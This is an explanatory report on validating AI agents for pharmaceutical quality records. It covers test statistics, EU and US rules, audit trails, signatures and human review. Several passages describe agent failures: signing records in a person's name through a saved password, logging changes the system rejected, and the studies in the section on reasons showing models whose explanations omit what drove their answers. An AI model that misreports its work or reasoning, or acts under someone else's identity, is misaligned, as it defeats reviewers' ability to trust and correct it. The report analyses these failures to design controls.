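If an agent fails a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The firm wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that an agent this bad would rarely get through. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

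n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the result is 299. If the agent passes all 299, the firm can state with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The table also shows how many cases the firm needs if it decides in advance to allow one failure.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures | Cases needed, one failure allowed |
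|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

To rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the firm would need 2,995 cases without a failure. Few firms have that many deviations of one kind, let alone experts with time to prepare the answers. A firm will usually have to rely on later checks as well as validation to catch rare but serious errors.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails one case in 200 would meet a 1 per cent limit, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 cases (0.995^299 ≈ 0.22). The firm may then be tempted to retest the unchanged agent on new cases. An agent with a 5 per cent error rate has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing 59 cases, but about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three such tests. Repeating the test until the agent passes is equivalent to "testing into compliance"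 in a laboratory. The record of how many times the firm has run the test helps protect against this.

The firm has to decide what counts as one case. An investigation report might contain 40 claims. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about a third of such reports will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). A firm that checks 299 claims from eight reports therefore learns little about how often a whole report is right. Running the agent five times on each of 60 deviations does not produce 300 independent cases, because the agent may make the same mistake each time it handles the same deviation.

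### Why the cases must resemble real use

The formula applies only to the kinds of cases in the test, and only if the firm samples them as they occur in real use. If the firm picks 299 tidy investigations with complete files, the test won't show how the agent handles the scanned pages, offline databases, and inconsistent descriptions of the same fault that occur in real investigations. A random sample of all deviations from the past two years would include many of these problems, provided that nobody removes the difficult cases. PIC/S requires firms to document and justify any exclusions.

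Even a random sample can miss a weakness in a small subgroup. Suppose 2 per cent of a firm's deviations are critical, and the agent classifies a quarter of those as minor but gets everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, so it has the same 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 cases. A random sample of that size would contain only about six critical deviations.

The firm would learn more by testing the critical deviations separately. If the agent misclassifies a quarter of them, the chance that it gets all 59 test cases right is less than one in ten million. Testing five subgroups with 59 cases each takes 295 cases, about as many as the single test. The firm could then rule out a 5 per cent error rate in each subgroup, but it would lose the stronger claim about the overall rate.

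A firm that has four critical deviations a year would need almost 15 years to collect 59. It can make more cases by changing real ones, for example by adding a contaminated batch or removing a page. These altered cases show whether the agent can handle problems the firm has thought of, but they are not a random sample of future deviations. PIC/S also discourages using generative AI to create test data or answers unless the firm can fully justify it. Until the firm has enough real cases, it could leave critical deviations to people.

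### Answers that change from run to run

The draft covers only deterministic models, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model usually chooses each next word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. A small difference early in an agent's run can lead it to search for a different word, open a different file, and reach a different conclusion.

Traditional test scripts have one expected result for each step, which does not work for an agent whose output varies. Köllisch, a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, points out that manufacturers already use statistics to validate variable processes, such as visual inspection, in which people look for defects in finished products. The same approach would work for an agent if the firm tested whether each draft lists all the affected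 batches instead of comparing its wording with a reference answer.

A deterministic system that handled a case correctly in the test will handle an identical case correctly later, but the next deviation will not be identical to a test case. For new cases, the firm can only estimate the system's error rate from a sample, as it would for a non-deterministic model, and the draft itself requires evidence that a model performs satisfactorily on new data. A deterministic model can also make the same mistake every time. These limits weaken the argument for using determinism to decide which models a firm may validate.

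Repeated runs are still useful because they show how far the firm can trust a single run. If an agent finds a missing batch in only four runs out of five, one run is not enough. The firm could run the agent several times and send any disagreement to an investigator, and it would then validate the whole procedure. Agreement between the runs would not prove the answer right, since they all use the same model and records.

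### When the agent should stop

A conventional classifier gives a confidence score with each answer. PIC/S requires firms to log this score where applicable and to set a threshold, so that the system makes a prediction only when suitable. An inspection camera might sort most tablets automatically but mark a blurred image "undecided" and leave it for a person to judge.

A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text. Drapeau warns that fluent, high-probability text can be entirely wrong. "The seal was worn" might be a likely sentence in an investigation report even if no one has examined the seal.

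The firm can instead have the agent give a percentage for each claim and test whether the percentages are accurate. ISPE suggests the Brier score, which is the average of

(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim to which the agent gives 90 per cent scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false, so lower scores are better. The method requires claims with known answers. ISPE also proposes measuring coherence and relevance, but neither would detect a well-written report that names the wrong cause.

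The surrounding software can mark an investigation "undecided" whenever the execution log shows that a request failed or a required record was not opened, so the firm does not have to rely on the agent's confidence. Validation should include cases in which necessary evidence is missing and count how often the system marks them undecided. It should also count how often the system marks an investigation undecided without good reason, because marking every investigation undecided would save no work.

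The draft similarly requires systems for critical uses to record which features of the input contributed to a decision. For an image, the system might highlight the scratch that led it to reject a vial. A language model's explanation is itself generated text, as Drapeau points out, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Links from each claim to the original records are easier to check, although they don't show the model's reasoning either.

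### When the supplier changes the model

Validation evidence applies to the version the firm tested. PIC/S would require the firm to put the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control before use. The firm would then have to document every change, decide whether to test again, and fully justify any decision not to. It would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes.

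The firm controls many of the changes that can affect an agent, but if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters. Drapeau argues that a firm cannot apply change control to changes it cannot observe. The draft revision of Annex 11 would address part of the problem by requiring contracts with service providers to cover how they release new versions and whether the firm can test them first. Köllisch recommends a controlled registry of approved model versions.

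Rerunning a fixed set of cases can reveal a large unannounced change to an agent, but it can't reliably reveal a small one. If an agent's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, it will fail at least one of 59 cases about 95 per cent of the time. If the rate stays at 1 per cent, it will still fail at least one about 45 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^59 ≈ 0.45). A single failure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the supplier has changed anything.

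An agent can also change without a new version. The draft excludes models that adapt during use by incorporating new data. A language model with fixed internal settings seems to avoid this exclusion, but an agent might keep notes from earlier investigations or search a growing collection of closed ones. If the firm closes an investigation with the wrong cause, the agent may use it as a precedent the next day. The firm needs to decide which additions are ordinary data and which could change the agent's behaviour enough to require a new test.

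### The dispute over generative AI

The draft's most disputed sentence is that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the manufacturing branch of GxP). In non-critical applications, qualified people would be responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable. If a firm has done less testing of a model that assists human decisions, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 would shift more of the burden to the human reviewer.

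The draft covers only models that stay fixed and give repeatable outputs, so it excludes generative AI, whose outputs are not repeatable. It gives no other reason, but EMA's later questions to experts show what concerns regulators. EMA asked, among other things, whether safeguards can reliably prevent or detect invented data, and whether they still work after a supplier updates the model. It also asked about uses where a fault may be hard to detect but have a high impact on the patient. An agent's failure to read a batch record could easily be such a fault.

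Industry groups argued that the rule should depend on the risk of the use rather than the type of model. ISPE proposed allowing generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical applications if a firm has rigorously evaluated them and can justify the risk. It objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, noting that existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It also warned that excluding newer models would restrict innovation.

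ISPE criticized the term "direct impact", which the draft does not explain, and this criticism is particularly relevant to agents. One firm might consider an agent that writes deviation investigations non-critical because a person approves each one, while another might consider it critical because what it writes could determine whether a batch reaches patients. ISPE feared that this uncertainty would make firms too cautious, but it could equally lead them to choose the more convenient label.

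A risk-based rule would also be harder to apply. An inspector can tell fairly quickly whether a firm uses a language model in a critical process. Judging whether the firm has reduced the risk enough requires measured error rates, representative test cases and a human baseline, which many firms lack. ISPE weakens its case by also proposing to remove much of the draft's detail on independent test data, because firms would need such data to justify an exception.

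The consultation ended in October 2025. EMA (2026) told industry associations in February that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that the final text should appear by the end of the year. Regulators took no position on the request to allow generative AI in critical uses. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' working group, said at a conference in April that the review of comments on Annex 22 was complete. A major theme in the comments, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies outright.

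Cuddy told O'Connell (2026) in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to the impact of each use and how firms can reduce its risks.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the first day, experts discussed six topics in open session, including validation, human oversight and technical reliability. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry associations, including ISPE, to lead all six discussions. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private the next day. EMA had asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. If the final text allows generative AI in some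 critical uses, the answer will largely determine which ones.

### The rules in late 2026

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The inspectors' work plan, summarised in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for both Annex 22 and the revised Annex 11. But EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. The Annex 11 revision had received about 2,900 comments, and in April the drafting group expected to finish reviewing them over the summer.

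The more general European rules on validation, in Annex 15, are also under revision. ECA Academy's *Corrigendum* (2026) gives December 2026 for the draft and April 2028 for publication. In the meantime, inspectors have new PIC/S recommendations on qualification and validation. GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026* reports that these replaced a 2007 version on 1 October 2026. They are guidance and have no legal force of their own.

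A firm that validates an agent now may therefore have to revise its documents when the final texts appear. Its test cases and measured human error rates should remain useful under either version of Annex 22. If the final version keeps the exclusion, however, the firm will not be able to use the agent in critical applications in the EU, even if the agent passes every test.

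## Records that agents write: attribution, audit trails and signatures

Once an agent has passed its validation tests, it starts making entries in real quality records. Suppose that in the yield investigation the agent copies the lower yield limit of 95 per cent from the superseded master record, then finds the approved version and corrects the figure to 97. The correction is right, but an inspector who opens the file four years later will still need to know what changed the limit, who authorised the change, and what the figure was before.

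Regulators wrote their record-keeping rules for people. Most of the rules work for AI agents with little change, but the signature rules exclude agents, and some audit trail rules, read literally, might not cover them.

### Which rules are in force

eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) contains the US rules on electronic records and signatures, which are in force. Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, apart from some food records, so it applies to an agent's entry in a batch record or a deviation file.

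In Europe, the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025), under this version firms should consider an audit trail based on risk, but it does not mention shared accounts or specify who should review the trail. The 2025 draft has rules on all three. A companion draft on documentation, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, explicitly covers records that a firm produces with AI and makes the firm accountable for their integrity.

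Neither draft is in force. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final texts of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 to the European Commission, which then has to publish them. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described both as works in progress. The drafts are a useful guide to what inspectors want, but their wording may change.

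### Whose account made the entry

Under the draft of Chapter 4, a record is attributable only if a reader can tell which "individual or computerised system" performed a task and when. An agent can therefore be the author of an entry if the record identifies the agent.

The easiest way to connect an agent to a quality system is to let it log in as the investigator, Anna Meyer in this example. If the agent then changes the yield limit, the audit trail shows that Meyer changed it, and nobody can separate her entries from the agent's. The PIC/S draft of Annex 11 would require each user to have a unique, personal account and to keep the password from all other users. The draft treats any shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity. Putting ten agents on one account creates the same problem, because a reader cannot tell which agent made an entry.

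Each agent should therefore have its own account, named to show that it belongs to an agent, and an employee who is responsible for it. The draft would limit every account to the access its user needs, and managers would regularly confirm that the access is still appropriate. The agent in the yield investigation needs to read batch and maintenance records and write to one deviation file. ISPE, in its comments on the draft, asked regulators to restore the requirement for an inventory of systems. A firm with many agents would need such a list to know which accounts are still in use.

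To identify the agent, the record needs to include the account name and the versions of the model, instructions and tools, because a new model or new instructions can change the agent's behaviour while the account name stays the same.

The audit trail rules don't clearly cover changes made by agents. Part 11 requires a trail of "operator entries and actions", and the draft of Annex 11 would have systems log "all manual user interactions". An agent that changes a record through a software interface is not clearly an operator, and its changes are hard to call manual. A firm could follow the wording and leave these changes out of the audit trail, although Chapter 4 would still require the firm to be able to trace them. The safest approach is to log every change, whatever its source.

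Part 11 also requires checks to ensure that only authorised individuals can alter a record. This suggests that a firm should be able to trace an agent's right to change a record back to a person authorised to change it. The rule can hardly require a person to type every value, since laboratory instruments have long sent results to databases automatically.

### Why an agent cannot sign

Under Part 11, an electronic signature is one that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legal equivalent of a handwritten signature. Section 11.100 requires each signature to be "unique to one individual", and nobody else may use it. The firm must also verify the person's identity before issuing it. An agent therefore cannot sign entries, though it can make them. The PIC/S draft of Chapter 4 similarly treats a signature as the legally binding will of the signatory, who must be qualified for the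 task.

The danger is that an agent signs as someone else. Unless a signature uses biometrics, Part 11 requires two components, such as an identification code and a password. When a person signs several records in one session, only the first signing needs both. If Meyer signs one record and then leaves an agent working in her browser, which has saved her password, the agent might be able to sign the next 40 records in her name. Part 11 requires firms to set up signatures so that nobody can use another person's unless at least two people collaborate, and a saved password removes that protection. The draft of Annex 11 would not let a system rely on an earlier login when someone signs.

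Section 11.50 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If Meyer signs the agent's draft as its author, the record doesn't show that an agent wrote it. It would be more accurate to name the agent as the drafter and have Meyer sign for review or responsibility, if she has reviewed the draft.

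Section 11.70 requires a link between each signature and its record, so that nobody can cut or copy the signature into another record by ordinary means. The rule targets forgery, but it also matters when an agent uses an earlier investigation as a template and copies the approval block with the rest of the text. Under the draft of Annex 11, a system must either prevent changes to a signed record or show the changed record as unsigned, so someone has to sign again even if the agent only corrects a spelling mistake after approval.

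### Recording the work as it happens

The draft of Chapter 4 would require contemporaneous records of decisions as well as actions, including what influenced a decision. The draft of Annex 11 specifies that systems should record audit trail data when events happen, not at the end of the process.

An agent's final report cannot meet this standard. The model generates it after the last tool call, which may be hours after the first. In a long run, the agent's software may have replaced earlier results with a summary to make room in the context window, so the model may no longer have the text it is reporting on. The model also has no clock, so a time in the report, such as 10:41 for opening a record, is reliable only if it came from a tool result.

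The agent's report is like a batch record that an operator fills in from memory at the end of a shift, but the execution log is contemporaneous if the software writes each entry when the call happens. The draft of Chapter 4 distinguishes records, which are evidence of actions, from reports, which present results and conclusions. The agent's closing message is a report under that distinction, even if it lists the files the agent opened.

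An agent can also make the audit trail less informative by submitting all its changes at the end. If it submits 30 changes together, the trail will correctly show 30 changes in the same second, but not when or in what order the agent decided on them. The firm can have the agent submit each change separately, or link each one to the relevant entries in the execution log.

### Why a summary is not the original

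The original record is the first capture of the information. The draft of Chapter 4 also requires the firm to keep that capture in dynamic form if it was dynamic, meaning that a reader could search the data or work with it.

Laboratories often measure a drug by chromatography, which produces a trace with a peak for each substance. The area under a peak shows how much of the substance is present and depends on where the analyst or software sets the peak's start and end. Suppose an agent summarises a trace as "assay 99.1 per cent, no unknown peaks". A reviewer with only this summary cannot move the boundaries, recalculate the result or enlarge a small bump near the baseline, all of which the original file allows. An image of the trace would show the bump but not allow a recalculation.

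An agent can also make errors when it copies a number, because its language model generates the number as text. It could read 88.6 in one system and enter 86.8 in another. In the draft of Annex 11, validated interfaces are preferred to manual transcription for moving critical data between systems. A firm should treat an agent's entry as a manual transcription and check it against the source. It would be safer to have the agent select the record and let ordinary software copy the value.

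Some of what an agent writes is an original record. For example, if it classifies a deviation as minor, its output is the first record of that judgement. An employee may change the classification to major, but the earlier entry has to remain visible because Part 11 does not allow changes to obscure previously recorded information.

A summary can also count as raw data. The draft of Chapter 4 would have firms define as raw data at least everything they base quality decisions on. If the quality unit releases a batch based on an agent's summary, the firm would arguably have to keep the summary as raw data, along with the records behind it.

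### The other criteria

The table applies the rest of ALCOA+ to an agent's entries. Its last row covers a tenth criterion, traceable, which the draft of Chapter 4 adds under the name ALCOA++.

| Criterion | What an agent's entry needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Clear wording, with figures and units | "Yield normal", without the yield or the limits |
| Accurate | Agreement with the source record | The report gives a limit from a superseded version |
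| Complete | Failed calls, repeated runs and version details | The log leaves out two requests that returned errors |
| Consistent | The same units, date formats and rounding throughout | "03/04/2027" means March in one entry and April in another |
| Enduring | Storage for the whole retention period | The supplier deletes the log after 30 days |
| Available | Access for reviewers and inspectors | Only the software team can open the log server |
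| Traceable | Identifiers for each source and its location | The report cites "the master record" without a version |

The retention period is long compared with the time a language model stays available. Under the draft of Chapter 4, a firm must keep batch documents until one year after the batch expires or five years after it is certified for release, whichever is later. If a firm certifies tablets with a three-year shelf life in January 2027, it must keep the documents until January 2032. The supplier will probably have withdrawn the agent's model by then, so the firm cannot rely on running the agent again to answer an inspector's question.

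### One change, recorded badly and well

The next table shows two invented entries for the correction to the yield limit. Each row is a field that a sound record of an agent's action should contain.

| Field | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | A. Meyer | Agent account DEV-AGENT-02 |
| Version | Blank | Model release 5.2; instructions version 14; tools version 9 |
| Who authorised it | Blank | A. Meyer, who assigned investigation D-412 at 09:12 |
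| What changed | "Investigation updated" | Investigation D-412, lower yield limit |
| Old value | Blank | 95% |
| New value | 97% | 97% |
| Time | 17:00, when the run ended | 10:42:07, UTC+1 |
| Inputs | "Master record" | Master record M-118, version 7, approved |
| Tool calls | Blank | Execution log, entries 212 to 214 |
| Stated reason | "Corrected error" | Text generated by the agent: "Version 7 gives 97%; I had used version 6" |
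| Reviewer | A. Meyer | B. Osei, who compared the limit with M-118 version 7 at 14:20 |

The new value in the poor entry is correct, and Meyer did start the agent. But the entry doesn't show that the agent was using a superseded document, so nobody has a reason to check whether other figures in the report came from that document. The good entry includes the old value and the version numbers, which would prompt that check.

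A good entry names the person who assigned the task and the agent that carried it out. If an employee approved the specific change recorded, the entry should name that employee too. If a scheduled process started the agent, the entry should identify the process and the person responsible for it.

Osei can review the entry because she did not take part in the investigation. The draft of Annex 11 would require reviewers of an audit trail to be "personnel not directly involved" in the activities under review. Meyer would not qualify because she assigned the work. A second agent would not qualify either, though the draft encourages reviewers to use software tools. Reviewers would normally finish the review before the firm releases the batch. They would not have to read every entry, but they would look for signs of trouble such as omissions, errors and repeated activities.

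An agent can make hundreds of entries in an hour, so reviewers need to be able to filter them. The draft would require a complete electronic copy that people can search and sort, not a flat, locked file. If the execution log is part of the system's data, exporting it as a PDF would not meet this standard.

### Why the receiving system should write the log

Part 11 requires computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" the date and time of entries and actions. The deviation system in the example can do this because it already holds the old value, receives the new one, identifies the account and has its own clock. It needs only the stated reason from the model.

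If an agent writes its own log, the log shows what the model generated, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the agent tries to correct a limit from 95 to 97 per cent in a locked deviation file. The system rejects the change, but the agent misses the error message and logs that it corrected the limit. The deviation system's own log would show the rejected request and a limit still at 95 per cent.

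The receiving system's audit trail may still omit what the agent read. Part 11 requires a trail of actions that create, modify or delete records, but not of actions that only open them. The batch system might have no entry for the four batch records the agent opened in the yield investigation, or for the two requests that failed. The firm can record all the agent's requests by routing them through a gateway, a separate program that logs each request and its result where the agent cannot alter them.

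With both logs, the firm can also check one against the other. If the deviation system shows a change from the agent's account but the gateway has no matching request, either the agent has another route into the system or someone else is using its account.

The people who run the agent should not control these logs either, since an engineer who gets the blame when the agent fails should not be able to delete the evidence. Under the draft of Annex 11, no user could edit an audit trail. Only a system administrator with no part in GMP work could change its settings or switch it off, and the trail would record either action.

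Part 11 calls a system "open" if the people responsible for its records do not control access to it. A hosted agent may be open in this sense if the supplier controls access to logs and other records stored on its servers. The firm would then need further measures where appropriate, such as encryption and digital signatures, to protect the records from creation to receipt.

### What a hash chain proves

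Even a separate log is useful only if nobody has changed it since it was written. One way to check is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function it is not feasible to find a second text with the same hash.

The draft of Annex 11 mentions hashes for two purposes. A firm that signs an electronic record on paper can print the record's hash on the signature page, and a firm that moves data to an archive can use a checksum to verify the copy before deleting anything. Neither use would reveal that someone had removed an entry from a log before the firm calculated the hash.

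A hash chain gives more protection by making each hash depend on all the earlier entries. If eₙ is entry number n, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ),

where the plus sign means joining the two texts. Suppose entry 212 shows that the agent opened version 6 of the master record, and someone later changes it to version 7. The hash of entry 212 no longer matches, and neither do those of entries 213, 214 and so on. Removing an entry or changing the order also breaks the chain.

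Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash from entry 212 onwards and produce a new chain with no visible break. The firm therefore has to store the latest hash where that person cannot change it, for example by sending it to the quality unit's server every hour. A rewritten log would not match the stored hash. Entries made since the last transfer are still unprotected, so more frequent transfers leave less time for tampering.

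The chain proves that the log has not changed since the firm stored the hash, but not that the entries were true when they were written. If the agent invents a batch yield and its software logs the figure as a query result, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also cannot reveal an action that was never logged, which is why the chained log in the experiment Zhao cites exposed none of the planted faults.

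### The reason an agent gives

The draft of Annex 11 would require systems to prompt users for a reason when they change a value, and would make checking that reason a key part of the audit trail review. An agent will always give a reason, usually a sensible one, but it may not describe what led the model to make the change.

Researchers have tested this by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

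Later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in the prompt and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and these rates should not be applied to current ones. But newer models can still give unreliable justifications. In the 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues, one vouched for every step of a defective proof.

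A firm could run the same kind of test on its own agent by having it classify 50 past deviations, then classify them again with a note on each form saying that the shift supervisor considers the event minor. Suppose the class changes in 12 cases, and the agent mentions the note in only 3 of those explanations. The other 9 would omit something that probably affected the result. The firm should also repeat the test without the note, because an agent's answers can vary from run to run.

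The reviewer can separate the justification in an entry from the agent's account of how it reached its decision. Osei can check "Version 7 gives 97 per cent" by opening the document. "I changed the limit because I read version 7" is a claim about what caused the agent's behaviour. The log can show that the agent received version 7 before it made the change, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it.

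Osei can approve the correction on the first claim alone, because the limit is right whatever led the agent to change it. The second claim matters more when the firm wants to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent's classifications depend on the supervisor's opinion, the firm won't learn that from the file, even if the justifications in it are sound.

### Which prompts and drafts to keep

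Part 11 and the draft of Chapter 4 do not mention prompts, the text a firm gives to a model, so whether to keep them depends on how one reads the more general rules. Under the draft, a record would be complete if it contains all the information critical to recreating an event, with the level of detail depending on how critical the information is. Processed data would also have to be traceable enough to reconstruct the processing.

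The case for including prompts is strong. The agent's finding of a worn seal is better evidence if Meyer asked it to "investigate the low yield" than if she asked it to "write up the seal failure as the root cause", and a reviewer would need the prompt to know which she did. The agent's standing instructions work like a written procedure, and firms already keep old versions of their procedures.

The main argument against keeping everything is that people do not keep everything from human work. An investigator's discarded sentences and half-formed theories are not part of the batch history. A saved prompt also does not guarantee the same output, because the model may answer differently each time. Prompts can contain personal data or trade secrets, and a large archive may make the few entries that matter hard to find.

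Storage cost is a weaker objection. If an investigation takes 300 model calls and the firm saves the full input each time, at an average of 400 kilobytes, it would store 120 megabytes per investigation. At 1,000 investigations a year, the total would be 120 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Most of it would be repetition, since each input contains much of the previous one.

Agent drafts also differ from human drafts when staff can rerun the agent in minutes. Suppose Meyer runs it three times, and it identifies the seal as the cause once and an incorrect tablet count twice. If she keeps only the first run, the file shows a clear finding and omits the disagreement between runs. The draft of Annex 11 includes repeated activities among the things audit trail reviewers should look for, but they can find them only if the firm keeps every run, including the ones nobody used.

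A reasonable minimum would therefore include each version of the standing instructions, every task prompt, all tool calls and results, and the final output of every run. If a source document might change, the firm should save a copy or be able to retrieve the exact version. It should also keep the agent's draft alongside the signed version so readers can see what people changed. Draft Annex 22, as Pharmaceutical Online describes it, would require records of human review where a person makes the decision with a model's input. The firm could discard wording that the agent replaced within a run, provided nobody relied on it and it was never saved in a regulated record.

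It is harder to decide whether to keep the model's written reasoning. It can help an investigator find where a run went wrong, for instance if the text mentions the failed requests and then says nothing more about them. But it may give a misleading account of the decision, and some suppliers provide only a summary of it. Where the full text is available, a firm has good reason to keep it for critical work and to label it as generated text, so that later readers do not mistake it for evidence of what the agent did.

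## Review and approval by qualified people

The good entry for the corrected yield limit shows that Osei compared the figure with the approved master record, but not how often she finds such errors or whether she would have found this one if the agent had not corrected it first. Drug regulations rely heavily on people in her position. In April 2026, FDA issued a warning letter to a firm where nobody had reviewed what its AI agents wrote.

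### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the site in October 2025. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and the firm had not reviewed them.

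The inspectors also found that the firm had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The firm replied that it had not known validation was required because its agent "never told" it.

FDA based the finding about the documents on section 211.22(c). The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires the quality unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Section 211.100 adds that the departments concerned must draft, review and approve production procedures, and that the quality unit must then review and approve them. FDA also cites that section as the source of the duty to validate the process.

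Neither section prohibits drafting with AI. The violation was the missing review, and the letter does not identify a mistake in any of the AI-written documents. Even a correct specification would have broken the same rule if nobody in the quality unit had reviewed it.

The missing process validation is a different kind of failure, because a reviewer could have checked every sentence of the agent's procedures without noticing that a whole activity was absent. To notice, she would need to know section 211.100 or work from a list of what the regulations require. Purolea was using its agent as a regulatory adviser, and section 211.34 (eCFR) requires consultants to have enough education, training and experience to advise on their subject. The firm must also keep a record of their qualifications. An agent has no such qualifications to record, and the manufacturer remains responsible if it gets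 bad advice from any source.

Purolea had already stopped making drugs. Under FDA's warning letter, if it resumes and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Read literally, that requirement covers a casual answer about a cleaning method as well as a finished specification. A warning letter binds only its recipient, but other firms can expect inspectors to take a similar view. FDA also wants Purolea to notify it before restarting production and recommends that a qualified consultant audit the entire operation.

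Three paragraphs of the letter are about AI, but most of it describes ordinary failures. The inspector saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when open. The firm released drugs without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some with a risk of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. It relied instead on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

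The case makes clear who must review an agent's documents. But a firm in this condition would probably have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI, so the case provides little evidence about how agents fail in a firm whose quality unit does its job.

### When a machine can replace one of two people

Section 211.68(c) lets automated equipment replace one of the two people otherwise required for some production steps, as long as a person checks the equipment's work. When FDA added this paragraph, drug makers asked for more leeway. FDA's replies, in *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008), predate AI agents by well over a decade but answer several questions about them.

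One commenter wanted FDA to let equipment check a person's work, for example by having a barcode scanner confirm that an ingredient added by hand is the right one for that step. FDA acknowledged that such a system might be possible but would not change the rule. It also refused to let equipment both perform a step and check it. Another commenter argued that validated software is already an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching. FDA disagreed because evidence that a system worked before use does not replace checking how it performs in use.

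The human check does not have to be exhaustive. FDA does not normally expect anyone to repeat automatic calculations by hand, and it reworded the rule to make this clear. Where equipment adds components continuously over a long period, nobody has to witness each addition. The firm needs an oversight system that would reveal a malfunction, and the person checking needs suitable training.

FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982) requires a firm that uses a computer to check production steps to show that the computer checks for the same conditions a human would, at least as accurately. According to the 2008 replies, this policy doesn't remove the need for human oversight.

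An agent would fail this test for many physical steps. When an operator dispenses 20 kilograms of active ingredient, the second person can see a torn bag or a powder of the wrong colour. An agent that reads the weight from the scale and the code from the label examines neither the bag nor the powder. For a text task, such as finding blank fields in a batch record, the agent may examine everything a person would. The firm would then have to show that the agent is at least as accurate as the people who do the task, which requires measuring their accuracy too.

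The table applies the rules to five tasks.

| Task | What an agent could do | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a yield | Run the calculation, if the firm checks the system under a written programme | One person verifies the result |
| Verify a yield that a person calculated | Point out a discrepancy | A second person verifies the yield |
| Prepare a master production record | Draft the text | One person prepares and signs the record, and another checks and signs it |
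| Review a laboratory test | List missing or unusual data | A second person reviews the original records |
| Review a batch before release | List gaps and values outside limits | The quality unit reviews and approves the records |

The agent replaces a person only in the first row, and ordinary software would do that calculation more predictably. FDA declined to extend the exception to laboratory records, reasoning that a person typically starts an automated test and makes sure the equipment works, so the machine does not replace that person.

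Master production records, which Purolea's agents wrote, need particular care because two people must sign them. If an agent writes the draft and the first person signs after a quick look, the record will have two signatures even though only the second person has examined it closely. To avoid this, the first signer has to do the preparer's work, such as checking each weight and limit against the development data.

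### Testing the tool or checking its output

Aviation has the clearest rule on how much a firm must know about a tool before relying on it. Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard published by RTCA in 2011, a firm must qualify a tool, meaning gather formal evidence that it is dependable, if the tool automates, reduces or eliminates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The firm does not have to qualify the tool if engineers verify all of the output in the usual way.

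A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The requirements are strictest for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software and lighter for tools that could only fail to detect one. The requirements for a checking tool are stricter if engineers use its clean result to justify dropping another check.

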